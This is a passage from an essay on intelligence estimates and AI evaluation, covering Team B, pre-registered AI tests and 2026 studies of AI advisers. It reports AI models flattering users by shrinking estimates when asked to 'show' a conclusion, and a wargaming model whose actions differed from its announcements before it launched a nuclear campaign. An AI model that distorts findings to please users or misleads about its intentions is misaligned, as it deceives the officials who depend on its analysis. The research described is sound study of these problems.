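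Team B concluded that the official analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. In its view, Soviet leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Assuming that an adversary thinks like oneself, known as mirror-imaging, had also contributed to the belief in a missile gap, but that time it led analysts to overrate the Soviet Union.

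Several of Team B's judgments about Soviet forces proved badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway. Analysts reasoned in a similar way about Iraq's weapons before 2003. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, reviewed the declassified records and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong. A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates had also regularly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

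Team B's defenders reply that its task was to judge Soviet aims, not to count bombers. They point out that in the 1960s American analysts underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. They also cite Warsaw Pact war plans, opened after the Cold War, that called for the early use of nuclear weapons. Those plans are good evidence that Soviet generals prepared to fight a nuclear war, but not that Soviet leaders believed they could win one.

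The exercise could not have been a fair test, because the organisers chose members who saw the Soviet Union as more threatening than the intelligence agencies did. Such a panel might catch an underestimate of the threat but was unlikely to notice an overestimate. Adding a panel of people who thought the threat was exaggerated would have made the exercise fairer, and asking every panel for numerical forecasts would have let later officials score their accuracy.

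Even after a fair competition, a leader still has to decide whom to believe. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy had a nearly accurate estimate, but the government sidelined it.

### Fairer tests of AI

Evaluators can make it harder to pick convenient results by fixing their tests in advance. Suppose two equally good AI models each have an even chance of winning any of ten tests. If one model's developer can publish whichever five results it likes, it has a 62% chance of being able to show five wins out of five. If it has to name the five tests beforehand, the chance is 3%.

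CAISI committed to its tests for DeepSeek V4 in advance, but an evaluator that does this could still pick tests it expects a model to fail. CAISI gave V4 an overall score of 800, plus or minus 28, while the best American model scored 1,260. The margin of error covers statistical error in the results, but not the possibility that a different set of tests would have measured V4 better.

An evaluator with nothing to sell has no commercial reason to exaggerate, but a government agency may feel pressure to support its government's policies. A joint evaluation by two countries reduces this risk, because each country's officials can object if the other's distort the results, but it doesn't help if both countries share the same bias. The United States and Britain evaluated Kimi K3 together, but they are close allies, so Chinese officials have little reason to see them as neutral.

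Joint evaluators also depend on access to the model. Because of how K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. An evaluation that included China would be more convincing to both governments. But to measure the real gap between them, each side would have to let the other test its unreleased models, and a government that thinks a secret model gives it an advantage has good reason to refuse.

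None of these safeguards can stop a leader from believing whichever result he prefers. For example, people who wanted to dismiss K3 and people who wanted to raise the alarm about it could both find support in its test results. Ministers could limit this by agreeing before an evaluation which result would change their policy. They could still break the agreement, but their colleagues would notice.

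### AI systems in a crisis

AI systems have no careers to protect, so they might give a leader more honest estimates than his officials do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash judged their rivals when playing the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move and chose its own.

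The models often forecast well in games without a deadline. In games with one, they sometimes identified danger signals and still forecast restraint. In one game, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's actions often differed from its announcements. Gemini still predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons and mobilise its conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

Another of Payne's examples is weaker. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. An all-out nuclear war followed because one of the game's random accidents escalated the move GPT-5.2 had chosen, a final nuclear warning. Gemini's forecast was therefore close to what GPT-5.2 had decided to do.

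Payne's results don't show whether a human leader would have forecast better alone or with a model's help, because the models played leaders rather than advising them and no people played the same games. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released much stronger models since. Still, a leader shouldn't assume that a model's forecast takes account of every danger the model has listed. The leader should also check whether the model has considered a compromise, because the models in Payne's games never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing.

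### Do AI advisers flatter or correct?

An AI adviser may also adapt its analysis to what the user wants. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models invented data on hospital prices, in which mergers had raised prices by an average of about 4% by the end of the period. They asked the models to determine the effect, to show that prices had risen, or to show that prices had not risen. Several of the models that were most accurate when asked neutrally reported much smaller effects when asked to show that prices had not risen.

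The models changed their estimates as well as their presentation. The word "show" is partly an instruction, and a human assistant might also have complied. But an official who asks an AI system to show that China is far behind could still get a distorted answer, even from a model that scores very well on ordinary tests.

Flattery can mislead people even if they reason perfectly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with the help of a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" learns little from seeing 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules. Only 5.9% of people who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples of it. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. Users who don't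 realise that a chatbot has picked its examples to suit their guess will treat those examples as independent evidence and become surer of a wrong answer.

A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people doing tasks such as investing money or predicting share prices. Their AI system flattered users and gave 63% more arguments for the option a user already favoured than against it. Even so, people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leanings, on average, than people who had no AI advice, and they were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected AI advice to strengthen people's initial leanings.

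The two experiments may differ because Conlon and Schwardmann's system gave people useful facts and counterarguments along with the flattery. An AI adviser could help an official who has overlooked something in the same way. But people in Conlon and Schwardmann's study became more confident as well as more accurate, so their calibration may not have improved. They had also only just formed their views, and the same advice might not move a leader who had believed for years that his country was ahead.

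Leaders may also avoid AI systems that challenge them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version. But people who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version found it less satisfying and less trustworthy. It changed their opinions no more often than the default version, though it more often made them less confident. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people also liked a system less when it flattered them more than usual. People may therefore prefer roughly the amount of flattery they already get.

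AI can teach people to be less certain, but it may have to understate its own confidence to do so. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, often close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers. When they later worked without AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Like Friedman's officials, they improved mainly by becoming less extreme.

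The researchers could tell that those probabilities were too cautious because they knew which cells were cancerous. Nobody has a comparable set of answers for who would win a war between the United States and China, so an official can't check whether an AI system's estimate is too cautious or too bold.
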